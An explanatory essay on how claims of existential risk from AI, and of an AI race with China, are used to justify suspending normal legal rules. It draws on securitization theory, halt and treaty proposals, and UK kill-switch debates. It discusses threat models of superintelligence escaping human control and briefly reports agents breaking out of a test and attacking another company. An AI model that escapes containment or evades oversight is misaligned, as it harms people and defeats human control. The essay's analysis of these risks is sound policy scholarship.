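# Claims of Existential Risk from AI and the Suspension of Normal Rules

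## How a claim of existential threat can justify suspending rules

In the 2020s many scientists, executives and politicians came to argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life or leave it permanently diminished. Others, many of them in or near the US government, argued that the worse danger was a rival state, usually China, pulling ahead in AI. The first group mostly wants governments to restrain AI development, while the second wants them to speed it up. Yet some on each side argue that survival is at stake, that ordinary law and politics are too slow or too weak to secure it, and that governments should therefore act outside them.

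The main companies in the dispute are the *frontier developers*, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because a single model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry, its dangerous uses are harder to list in advance than those of a drug or an aircraft part. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second category includes outcomes that people would survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

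*Normal rules* are the ordinary procedures that bind governments and firms: legislation, public rulemaking, judicial review, competition law, permits and contracts. Under them, a US agency that wants to restrict a product usually needs statutory authority, publishes a draft rule, takes comments and defends the result in court. An *exceptional measure* bypasses or suspends such procedures, with a threat given as the reason. *Emergency framing* helps justify such measures by presenting an issue as a threat so grave and urgent that normal rules are too slow or too weak for it. Showing that a danger is grave is not enough, because a legislature has time to deal with a grave danger that is twenty years off. A speaker who wants an exception also has to show either that time is short or that the legislature could not do the job even with enough time.

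### Securitization

Scholars of international relations use the term *securitization* for the process by which a speaker persuades an audience that something is an existential threat warranting exceptional measures. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver coined the term. Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Their approach is called the Copenhagen School, after the city's peace research institute.

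Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* treats the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that changes the world as well as describing it, as when a bride says "I do". According to Wæver, an official who calls a development a security problem claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". Most people writing about the subject at the time treated security as a real condition that a country could have more or less of, and argued over whether threats to it included poverty and pollution as well as armies.

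On Wæver's account, survival carries such a right because some threats could "alter the premises for all other questions". A state that loses its independence may no longer be able to carry out its pension policy, so the threat to independence comes before pensions. This argument gives the threat priority over other issues. To justify suspending rules, the speaker must also claim that normal procedures would fail to deal with the threat, and much of the dispute over AI is about this second claim.

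Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the 1998 book, describes the parts of a securitization. A speaker (the "securitizing actor"), usually a minister, a government or some other influential member of an elite, claims that something threatens the survival of a thing the speaker wants to protect (the "referent object"). The referent object is often the state, but it may be an industry, a religious community or the climate. The speaker addresses the claim to an audience, which may be the public or a much smaller circle of politicians, generals or business leaders, and asks for a measure that ordinary procedure would not allow.

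In this scheme, an issue can be outside politics, openly debated as ordinary public policy, or treated as a security matter, which moves it "beyond the established rules of the game." The number of deaths an issue causes does not determine its category. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, but since September 2001 governments have cited terrorism, not traffic, to justify large-scale surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

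What counts as normal varies from place to place. Critics had taken the phrase "normal politics" for a compliment to liberal Europe; Wæver and Buzan (2020), in *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, replied that they meant whatever passed as normal until someone installed an exception. This relative definition helps with a puzzle in American law, where many emergency measures are perfectly legal. An *emergency power* is a legal authority that an official may use only, or more freely, after someone declares an emergency or a security need. It is lawful because Congress granted it, and exceptional because the official who uses it can skip the rulemaking, the hearing or the competitive bidding that would otherwise apply. (How a legislature ought to write such powers is a dispute of its own.)

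### When an attempt succeeds

The Copenhagen School calls a speaker's declaration of an emergency a "securitizing move". The move becomes "securitization" only if the relevant audience accepts it.

Wæver's own example of such a claim failing is Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades, the communist governments there had met dissent by declaring that order itself was in danger. This had worked because the ruling elites, the small audience whose support mattered, united behind whoever made the declaration. By 1989, in Wæver's reading, those elites had lost confidence in themselves, and when the final crisis came, nobody wanted to make the declaration.

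The relevant audience can be hard to identify. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* separates a legal audience, whose role comes from the state's own rules, from a political audience, which has its role because the speaker or the listeners believe it does. When a president asks for a new emergency power, Congress is the legal audience and may vote against it. A president who uses a power that Congress granted decades ago needs no new vote to begin, and mainly has to persuade his own officials and, if someone sues, a judge.

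Scholars also disagree about what has to follow once the audience is convinced. The security scholar Rita Floyd recalls that the 1998 book required an existential threat, emergency action, and a break with the rules that affects relations between the parties. Critics object that speakers in liberal democracies who convince their audience do not always adopt exceptional policies. Stritzel (2007), who finds the theory often too vague and in tension with itself, quotes a later and looser wording by Buzan and Wæver, under which it is enough to "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures". If a government persuaded everyone that AI is a mortal danger and then passed an ordinary statute after a year of hearings, it would not have securitized AI by the 1998 test, but it may have by the later wording. The stricter test is more useful for studying when rules give way, since it depends on what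 governments did rather than how alarmed they sounded.

The reverse process, *desecuritization*, returns an issue to ordinary politics. Wæver drew the idea from détente, the easing of East-West tension in Europe. Willy Brandt's West Germany tried to make the Eastern governments feel safer, so that they would have less excuse to treat each contact with the West as a threat. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" but did not mean it as a rule for all cases. Wæver and Buzan write that any securitization brings a logic of necessity, narrows choice and gives more power to a smaller elite. They still allow that a society may be right to accept these drawbacks where it needs to concentrate attention and resources on a danger. Some critics go further and argue that the climate crisis is dire enough that governments *should* securitize it. Wæver and Buzan also conceded to another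 critic, Claudia Aradau, that an issue can leave the security agenda without returning to open debate if experts take it over and manage it as a technical risk.

### Protecting humanity or protecting the nation

In most securitizations, the thing to protect is a state or a nation. In a 2009 article, Buzan and Wæver use the term *macrosecuritization* for cases where it is larger than a state, such as all humanity. Speakers then tie many smaller security claims to one central danger. In this literature, an "existential threat" is a threat to the survival of whatever the speaker wants to protect, so defeat in an AI race might be an existential threat to the United States without being an existential risk to humanity.

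*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) looked for both kinds of claim in twenty-five texts on AI from US government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Scientists and technical organisations mostly spoke for humanity, while government bodies spoke for the nation, though with different emphases. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times, and about 11% of its coded passages concerned militarisation and about 3% regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, under 2% concerned militarisation and about 20% regulation. The contrast is wide, but the sample is small, and a count of themes cannot show how readers took them.

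The same executive order included a reporting duty that was ordinary in content but exceptional in its legal basis. It required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class this as normal politics because drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have similar duties. They contrast it with a scheme under which a government would register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability, which they think would probably need a securitization first. Their classification is reasonable for the content of the duty, but Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for mobilising industry, without a new vote in Congress.

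Claims of a threat to the nation seem to last longer than claims of a threat to humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, drawing on Buzan and Wæver, suggest that this is because a state or civilisation has a clearly defined opponent, which strengthens its members' sense of who they are, while humanity has none. Nathan Sears's research on why great powers fail to unite against threats to everyone also supports this. The two kinds of claim do not always conflict. If the US government made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the same security measures would also keep out terrorists.

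### Security without a declared exception

The Copenhagen account focuses on the moment when someone declares a threat. Later researchers known as the Paris School, including Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, studied bureaucracies and surveillance technology and found that security also grows through routine administration. Officials add a database, a watch list or a screening step. Each addition is lawful and unremarkable, and no one announces an exception or asks an audience to accept one.

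The AI equivalents would be a licence condition, a clause in a procurement contract or a vetting rule for laboratory staff. A dozen of these could move much of the control over frontier developers to security agencies, and someone watching only for declared emergencies would miss all of it. The finding also gives reason to doubt that calmer language will solve the problem. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer talk of managing risks to talk of threats and enemies, because it fits ordinary regulation and leaves room for other countries to cooperate. But they admit that talk of risk can spread a vague, constant unease and make insecurity seem permanent.

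### Who decides on the exception

People may disagree about whether there is an emergency at all, which raises the question of who decides. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, based his definition of political authority on this question. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the line "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He reasoned that the drafters of a constitution cannot specify in advance the circumstances that will endanger it, and can at most name who may act. Whoever then decides that an emergency exists also decides which rules stop applying and for how long, and is not bound by them during that time.

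Schmitt thought a state needed such a figure. Critical Legal Thinking describes the Copenhagen School's theory as an inverted and critical version of his doctrine. The largest difference is that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde require an audience to accept the exception, whereas for Schmitt the decision is enough to make it. Wæver did not think acceptance was much of a safeguard. He compared pressing a ruling elite for fundamental change to playing a game in which the opponent can change the rules at any time, and he thought that self-serving use of the power to name threats "cannot easily be avoided".

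A president, a cabinet secretary, a legislature or a court might each claim final authority to decide whether an AI model is dangerous enough to justify an exception to the normal rules. The company that built the model holds much of the evidence and has a financial interest in the answer.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

The best-known claim of existential risk from AI is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on May 30, 2023. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

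The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three frontier developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The signatories had expertise and commercial influence, but apart from a few such as Congressman Ted Lieu they held no public office, and none of them could issue orders in the public's name. They wanted to protect humanity, so their claim was on the macro scale. They described the threat as extinction but did not specify a date, a mechanism or an enemy.

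The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* mentions experts, journalists, policymakers and the public, and says it aims to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the worry. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, adds the hope of bringing the subject "further into the overton window", the range of views people can voice without seeming like cranks. The audience therefore included the signatories' own colleagues.

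The fifth element, the exceptional measure, is missing. The signatories asked for the risk to be treated as a priority, but named no law to suspend, court to bypass or official to empower. In the accompanying release, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, went somewhat further and called for guardrails, new institutions and global action on the scale of the effort against nuclear war. Governments can pursue all of these through statutes and treaties. The release also cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said they believed that AI threatens humanity's future. Taken at face value, the poll shows an audience accepting a threat, but there was no exceptional measure for that audience to accept.

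Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the sentence differently. They class it as a threat-based macrosecuritization because it presents extinction as the danger, calls for urgent action and puts AI beside nuclear war, for which governments have taken exceptional steps before. Their reading has some merit. A comparison with nuclear weapons reminds people of secrecy and emergency command, and a later speaker can cite the signatories in support of measures they never mentioned. But in the researchers' own scheme, threat-based claims are distinguished by justifying exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action, and the signatories proposed neither. They also did not say how soon the danger might arrive. The researchers put the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, in the milder, risk-based class, although those scientists also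 warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". The scientists at the Dialogues had room to describe the governance they wanted, but the absence of such detail from a one-sentence statement is weak evidence that its signatories wanted something more drastic.

### What the theory leaves open

Securitization theory describes how people construct threats, not whether those threats are real. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note, calling an issue securitized implies only that somebody's portrayal of it has persuaded people. The same five elements would be present whether an astronomer had found an asteroid on course for Earth or a minister had invented a plot. Labelling a warning about AI a securitizing move therefore does not refute it, nor does the number of people who believe the warning confirm it. A charge of *threat inflation*, or presenting a threat as greater or more certain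 than the available evidence supports, requires evidence about the threat itself.

People who accept everything above can therefore still disagree about what governments should do, and they hold four main positions on AI. Advocates of exceptional limits argue that the existential risk is so large, and normal rules so slow, that governments should restrict or halt frontier development even where those rules would prevent it. Advocates of exceptional support make the *race argument* that a rival state's lead in AI is the main danger and justifies removing obstacles to domestic developers. Sceptics argue that claims of emergency mainly serve the companies and officials who make them, and that normal rules should stay in force. Advocates of powers defined in advance argue that a real emergency may well come, and that legislatures should decide beforehand who may declare one and when the resulting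 powers expire.

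## The case for exceptional limits on AI development

Governments usually learn to regulate a dangerous technology from its accidents. Investigators find out why an aircraft crashed, the authorities change the rules, and flying becomes safer. Advocates of exceptional limits on AI think this method would fail for *superintelligence*, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every strategically important activity. If such a system escaped control and killed everyone, or took power permanently, nobody could apply the lesson to a second attempt.

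Barnett and Scher (2025) make this case in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. They argue that the leading companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most mental work, and may reach superintelligence in the 2020s or 2030s, but that nobody understands these systems well enough to steer them reliably. They conclude that loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon, and that it would probably end in human extinction. This conclusion depends mainly on the step from poor understanding to probable extinction. Many AI researchers do not accept that step, and Barnett and Scher mostly refer readers to earlier papers for the argument.

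The advocates also doubt that legislation will arrive in time, and they can point to Britain. Before taking office in July 2024, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones complained that the government had since produced neither a consultation nor a draft bill. He added that ministers wanted to regulate how people use AI, and that this could not work on a system more intelligent than its regulator.

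The missing bill is weaker evidence than it looks that normal procedure is too slow. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which calls for such a law from inside the party, blames competing priorities. A British government with a majority can pass a bill within days when it wants to, so the delay suggests a lack of will more than a defect in the procedure. An emergency power would not fix that, because the same ministers would have to decide to use it.

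### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a general form of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), mostly using examples other than AI. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a drawn ball back.

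Bostrom argues that civilisation survived the invention of nuclear weapons because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Civilisation would then be ruined even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city.

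Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the gravest crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people and states have a wide range of motives. He defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He set this bar lower than existential risk because he thinks smaller disasters could already justify drastic remedies.

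From there the argument runs as follows:

1. The urn may contain a black ball. Bostrom calls this an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it does not.
2. Stopping all technological progress is hardly realistic, and would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing selected dangerous technologies makes sense, but it mostly buys time.
3. Changing people's motives would not be enough, because a few exceptions could be fatal.
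4. General protection therefore needs two new capacities: policing that can stop almost any individual from carrying out a forbidden act, and global governance that can compel states.
5. Both take years to build, while the warning could be as short as hours or days. Governments would therefore have to build them before anyone can see the danger clearly.

The fifth step turns a long-term worry into a case for acting early. Bostrom supports it with the example of the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them but achieved only limited disarmament over several decades.

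Bostrom's description of the policing is deliberately unpleasant. In the "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and passes it to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that watching the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of global output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year.

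Bostrom warns that even a system kept on standby amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on against its own citizens. One of his safeguards is to require several independent parties to consent before the system operates. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic, but he gives no historical example. He claims only that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and he leaves open whether that reason outweighs the dangers. Citing the paper as a call for a surveillance state, or as proof that one is necessary, overstates his claim.

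The paper's case for universal surveillance also applies less to AI than its best-known passage suggests. In a note, Bostrom describes a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless. In his typology, this race belongs with nuclear first strikes, where a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something disastrous. The main remedy for such cases is an authority that can restrain those actors. He thinks domestic surveillance might do little to help and could make conflict between states worse.

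### Supreme emergency

Bostrom asks which powers would prevent a catastrophe. An older question is whether a catastrophe can excuse breaking moral rules. The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave a much-discussed answer in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The laws and morals of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, but Walzer allowed an exception in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and horrifying, such as the destruction of a political community. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* gives the conditions more fully: the state must be the victim of aggression, it must be about to lose, and its defeat must bring extreme and widespread violations of human rights.

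Walzer's main example was the British bombing of German cities. He thought it defensible while Britain fought Nazi Germany alone and seemed close to defeat. In his view the exception lasted only as long as the emergency, so he condemned the later bombing, which killed far more people and continued after the United States and the Soviet Union had joined the war.

Human extinction plainly meets the second condition. Imminence is harder to establish. Walzer's exception applies only when disaster is close, whereas Bostrom argues that by then it may be too late to act. An advocate of exceptional limits can answer that imminence should be measured by the last moment when action would still work, even if the catastrophe itself is years away. That is a sensible reading for a harm that allows no second attempt at prevention. But it loosens the doctrine, because nobody can observe that moment, and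 people can claim at almost any time that it has arrived. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends Walzer partly on the ground that the exception is "tightly cabined", which would be much less true under this reading.

Two other problems with supreme emergency in war also apply to AI. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether an enemy could invoke it too. If the United States may break the rules to stop a Chinese superintelligence, China may presumably do the same to stop an American one. As Brown notes in *Michael Walzer (1935–present)*, lawyers do not recognise supreme emergency as legitimate grounds for suspending the rules of war, so it can at most excuse an official morally.

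Most proposed limits on AI, however, need much less than Walzer's permission to kill civilians. Closing a data centre costs investors and customers money, but it does not kill people as bombing a city does. A halt to AI training therefore does not have to meet the standard for killing civilians, although using force to impose the halt on an unwilling country might. How much evidence each step requires is a separate question.

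### Proposals to halt development

In a March 2023 essay for *TIME*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He wanted states to track every specialised AI chip sold and set a falling ceiling on the computing power that anyone could use for training. He said they should also be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. The armed forces of the participating states would enforce these limits. A legislature could enact the domestic measures by ordinary statute, but an airstrike on another state would violate the United Nations Charter unless it was in self-defence or approved by the Security Council.

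Barnett and Scher separate the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. Their "Off Switch" is the set of technical, legal and institutional systems needed to restrict dangerous AI worldwide, including ways to monitor specialised chips. The "Halt" is a global moratorium on frontier AI, lasting until researchers had justified confidence that they could resume without catastrophe, possibly decades later. States could build the Off Switch through treaties and legislation without suspending any normal rule, whereas the Halt would withdraw the ordinary freedom to do research and to use lawfully bought computers. Governments would enforce the Halt largely by controlling chips, but how they would do so is still partly unresolved. Their research agenda lists about 400 open problems, including which computers would need monitoring after a Halt and what an emergency response plan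 should contain.

In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a more detailed proposal, a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, which is less than outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Member states would track chips, inspect how their owners used them, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The research ban departs furthest from normal rules in a liberal democracy, where governments rarely forbid people to work on or publish an idea.

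David Krueger, who helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, calls for enforceable international limits on AI capabilities in an interview with Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. He suggests that the most robust way to end the AI race is to stop making advanced AI chips, and he looks mainly to the American and Chinese governments for enforcement. Halting production of these chips would end a lawful trade, and with it many uses of AI that nobody considers dangerous.

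In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed drastic limits by a more conventional route, an ordinary vote in Congress. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, their bill would ban superintelligence and pause AI development more generally until the country has safety regulations.

### The ControlAI campaign

In Britain most of the pressure for a ban comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and leads. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* dismisses the slower pace that the heads of several AI companies called for in 2026, saying that it "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". By Bostrom's reasoning this is too strong, since delay can give protective technology time to catch up. Miotti wants to ban only superintelligence, and wants agreements between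 countries to "prevent and deter" anyone from building it.

ControlAI has worked mainly through individual members of Parliament. In late 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned of future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control (House of Lords Library). Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a Lords debate on the warning in January 2026 and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

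By July 2026, more than 125 UK lawmakers were backing ControlAI's campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome, describes them as a coalition of parliamentarians "recognising superintelligence as a global and national security threat", but the government itself had not recognised it as one. The lawmakers spoke as individuals and made up less than a tenth of the two Houses. Their statement was not a resolution of Parliament or a ministerial decision, and it had no legal effect. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer leading the campaign, told Ahmed that formal recognition was still one of her goals.

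The label matters to campaigners even without legal force. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that once politicians treat AI safety as a security matter, they become more willing to accept the economic cost of restrictions, and companies have to deal with defence and security agencies as well as technology ministries. In securitization theory, the 125 lawmakers made a securitizing move directed at the government, the audience that could act on it.

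On September 8, 2026, Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. According to Mondaq, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise, displace or circumvent the relevant human authorities. Regulators could not reasonably wait for proof that a system had this ability, so the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources used to build one. Much of the bill's practical power would come from this provision, since chips, data and staff can be used for harmless systems as well as dangerous ones.

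More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for November 13. However, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged the bill unlikely to progress much further, because bills from individual members rarely become law without government backing.

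### Shutdown powers in Parliament

Sobel's ban would be ordinary legislation, whereas the "kill switch" he proposed earlier in 2026, with ControlAI's advice, would be an emergency power. It was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, supported by eleven MPs from several parties. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk to life, essential services or national security, the Secretary of State could order the system or a data centre to shut down. Operators would have to install the shutdown equipment in advance and hold regular drills, and could reopen only after taking steps to reduce the risk.

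Under the proposal, a minister could close a lawful business without first proving a case in court. Some of the normal rules would still apply, though. The government would have to give as much notice as possible, and the operator could challenge the order in the High Court.

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar last-resort power in the Lords. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government rejected the idea because blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it was still available or could be developed elsewhere. This is a good objection to relying on a national switch against superintelligence, but a poor one when attackers are using British data centres, a case Miotti had raised, because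 shutting those down could interrupt the attack wherever the model came from.

Then, in October, the government sought other powers, proposing a clause that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to the critical account *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). At the end of November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI able to improve itself without human direction would bring the world to "a dangerous tipping point". Unlike most signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, he held an office that could act on such a warning. But the measures in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* stay within normal politics: an international agreement on safety guardrails, openness from developers, independent testing and a new cabinet committee.

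### Enforcement and concentrated power

The main objection to exceptional limits is that any authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would itself be dangerous. A group that captured it could entrench itself, and its subjects might have no rival state to flee to or learn from. Bostrom raises this danger himself, and parts of his argument illustrate it. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, he says, a state that refused the necessary surveillance because its constitution protects privacy would resemble a failed state sheltering terrorists. Under his hypothesis, a single dominant superpower imposing safety on everyone else would be enough.

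Barnett and Scher take the danger seriously too. They rate their preferred path, the Off Switch and Halt, as low risk for loss of control of AI, misuse and war, but "mid" risk for locking the world into a bad regime. They also rate lightly regulated private development "mid" on lock-in, and a race led by the US government "high". The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but Barnett and Scher do at least answer the objection by comparing the alternatives. Leaving AI alone could also concentrate power, in a company or in the state that controls it.

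Proponents reply that their main tools are treaties and inspection, which governments use routinely. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, points out that states have reached agreements on contentious issues before, and argues that even the leading military powers have an interest in not losing control of their own systems. The reply works well for countries that join, because no normal rule is suspended when a legislature ratifies a treaty and inspectors visit under its terms. It works less well for a country that refuses, because a treaty does not bind outsiders. That leaves persuasion, economic pressure or the kind of force that Yudkowsky described.

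The reply is also hard to reconcile with the claim that legislation is too slow, since treaties usually take longer than statutes. Barnett and Scher can partly answer this objection, because if governments build the Off Switch now by normal means, they can use it quickly later. But governments need enough time to build it, and the more time they have, the weaker the case for going outside normal rules.

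How much power governments would need to enforce a halt depends largely on hardware. Frontier training in 2025 took many thousands of advanced chips, so inspectors could focus on a limited number of large sites, much as nuclear inspectors watch enrichment plants. Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. If researchers learned to train dangerous systems on a few ordinary machines, governments would have to watch far more people and places, and enforcement would come closer to Bostrom's Panopticon.

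## The case for exceptional support to win an AI race

A halt on AI development binds only the countries that accept it. People who make the race argument say that if the United States stopped and China continued, the world would still get superintelligence, and a one-party state would own it. They see falling behind as the emergency, so they would suspend the rules that slow American developers down.

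### Why second place could be fatal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI systems could do the work of AI researchers. Companies could then run millions of copies and fit a decade of progress into a year or less. A state that reached this point first would soon have weapons its rivals could not match. Aschenbrenner compared this with the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition with a technological lead of a few decades destroyed one of the world's largest armies with few losses of its own. If AI sped up military research as much as he expected, a lead of a year or two in AI could give a state a similar advantage, perhaps enough to disable an enemy's nuclear forces before it could fire them.

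*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the military danger in more detail. (Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer.) It distinguishes an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly", which would upset the nuclear balance. For example, AI might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. The paper compares the advantage a country would gain from being the only one with superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors' advantage over the Aztecs.

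The least certain step in this argument is the one from software to weapons. An AI system might design a new missile defence in a week, but people would still have to build factories, test the interceptors and deploy them, all while a rival with a working nuclear arsenal could see it happening. Cyberweapons don't require most of those stages, so an AI lead would probably matter first in cyberwarfare.

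Aschenbrenner's next premise is about the character of the Chinese government. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or change sides. A ruler with superintelligence could replace them with machines and use AI to check every citizen for disloyalty, and then nobody inside the country could remove him. If he also had a strategic monopoly, nobody outside could either. Humanity would survive, but with its prospects permanently reduced, which meets the definition of an existential risk. Advocates of the race argument can therefore say that they too are protecting everyone, not only their own country.

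But machine soldiers would remove the same check on an American president. Aschenbrenner trusts the checks and balances of the US constitution to hold, as they have for more than two centuries. That is a fair reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but it conflicts with asking for exceptional measures, which would loosen some of those checks.

The last premise is that only a country well ahead in the race can be cautious. Aschenbrenner argues that with a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend, say, an extra six months making sure its superintelligence was safe, but with a lead of one or two months, any pause might let China overtake it. He wants the laboratories to guard their models much better against Chinese spies, because a theft would erase the lead immediately.

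Aschenbrenner and the advocates of a halt both want time for safety research before anyone builds superintelligence, but they disagree about how much is needed. Aschenbrenner expects months to be enough, whereas Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last decades. If Barnett and Scher are right, no country could plausibly gain a long enough lead.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. It asked Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act,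 which requires suppliers to fill those orders before their other customers' orders. Others who make the race argument also call for faster permits and dedicated power supplies for data centres.

The DX rating would be lawful but exceptional, since it overrides ordinary contracts in the name of national defence. The strength of the commission's argument for it depends on whether China is really racing towards the same goal. Governments have misjudged a rival's progress before, as American officials did with the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s.

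The Trump administration makes the race argument in a more defensive form. After President Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that American laboratories with a substantial lead "are our shield" against foreign systems, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He was thinking partly of cyberattacks. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Trump himself says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he adds that "we have to watch it", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for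 "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred name for AI.)

Bessent asked for continued innovation, access to the best chips and "smart policy", all of which Congress and the agencies could provide by ordinary means. He also said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own advanced chips. If so, the case for skipping normal rules is weaker, because a country with a long lead has time to legislate and, by Aschenbrenner's reasoning, could also use some of that lead to work on safety. People who make the race argument rarely say how long a lead they would need before slowing down.

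### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept most of the premises about military power but do not conclude that the United States should race to build superintelligence. They argue that its rivals would have a reason to stop the project before it finished. If one state loses control of a powerful AI system in its hurry, every state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate the others.

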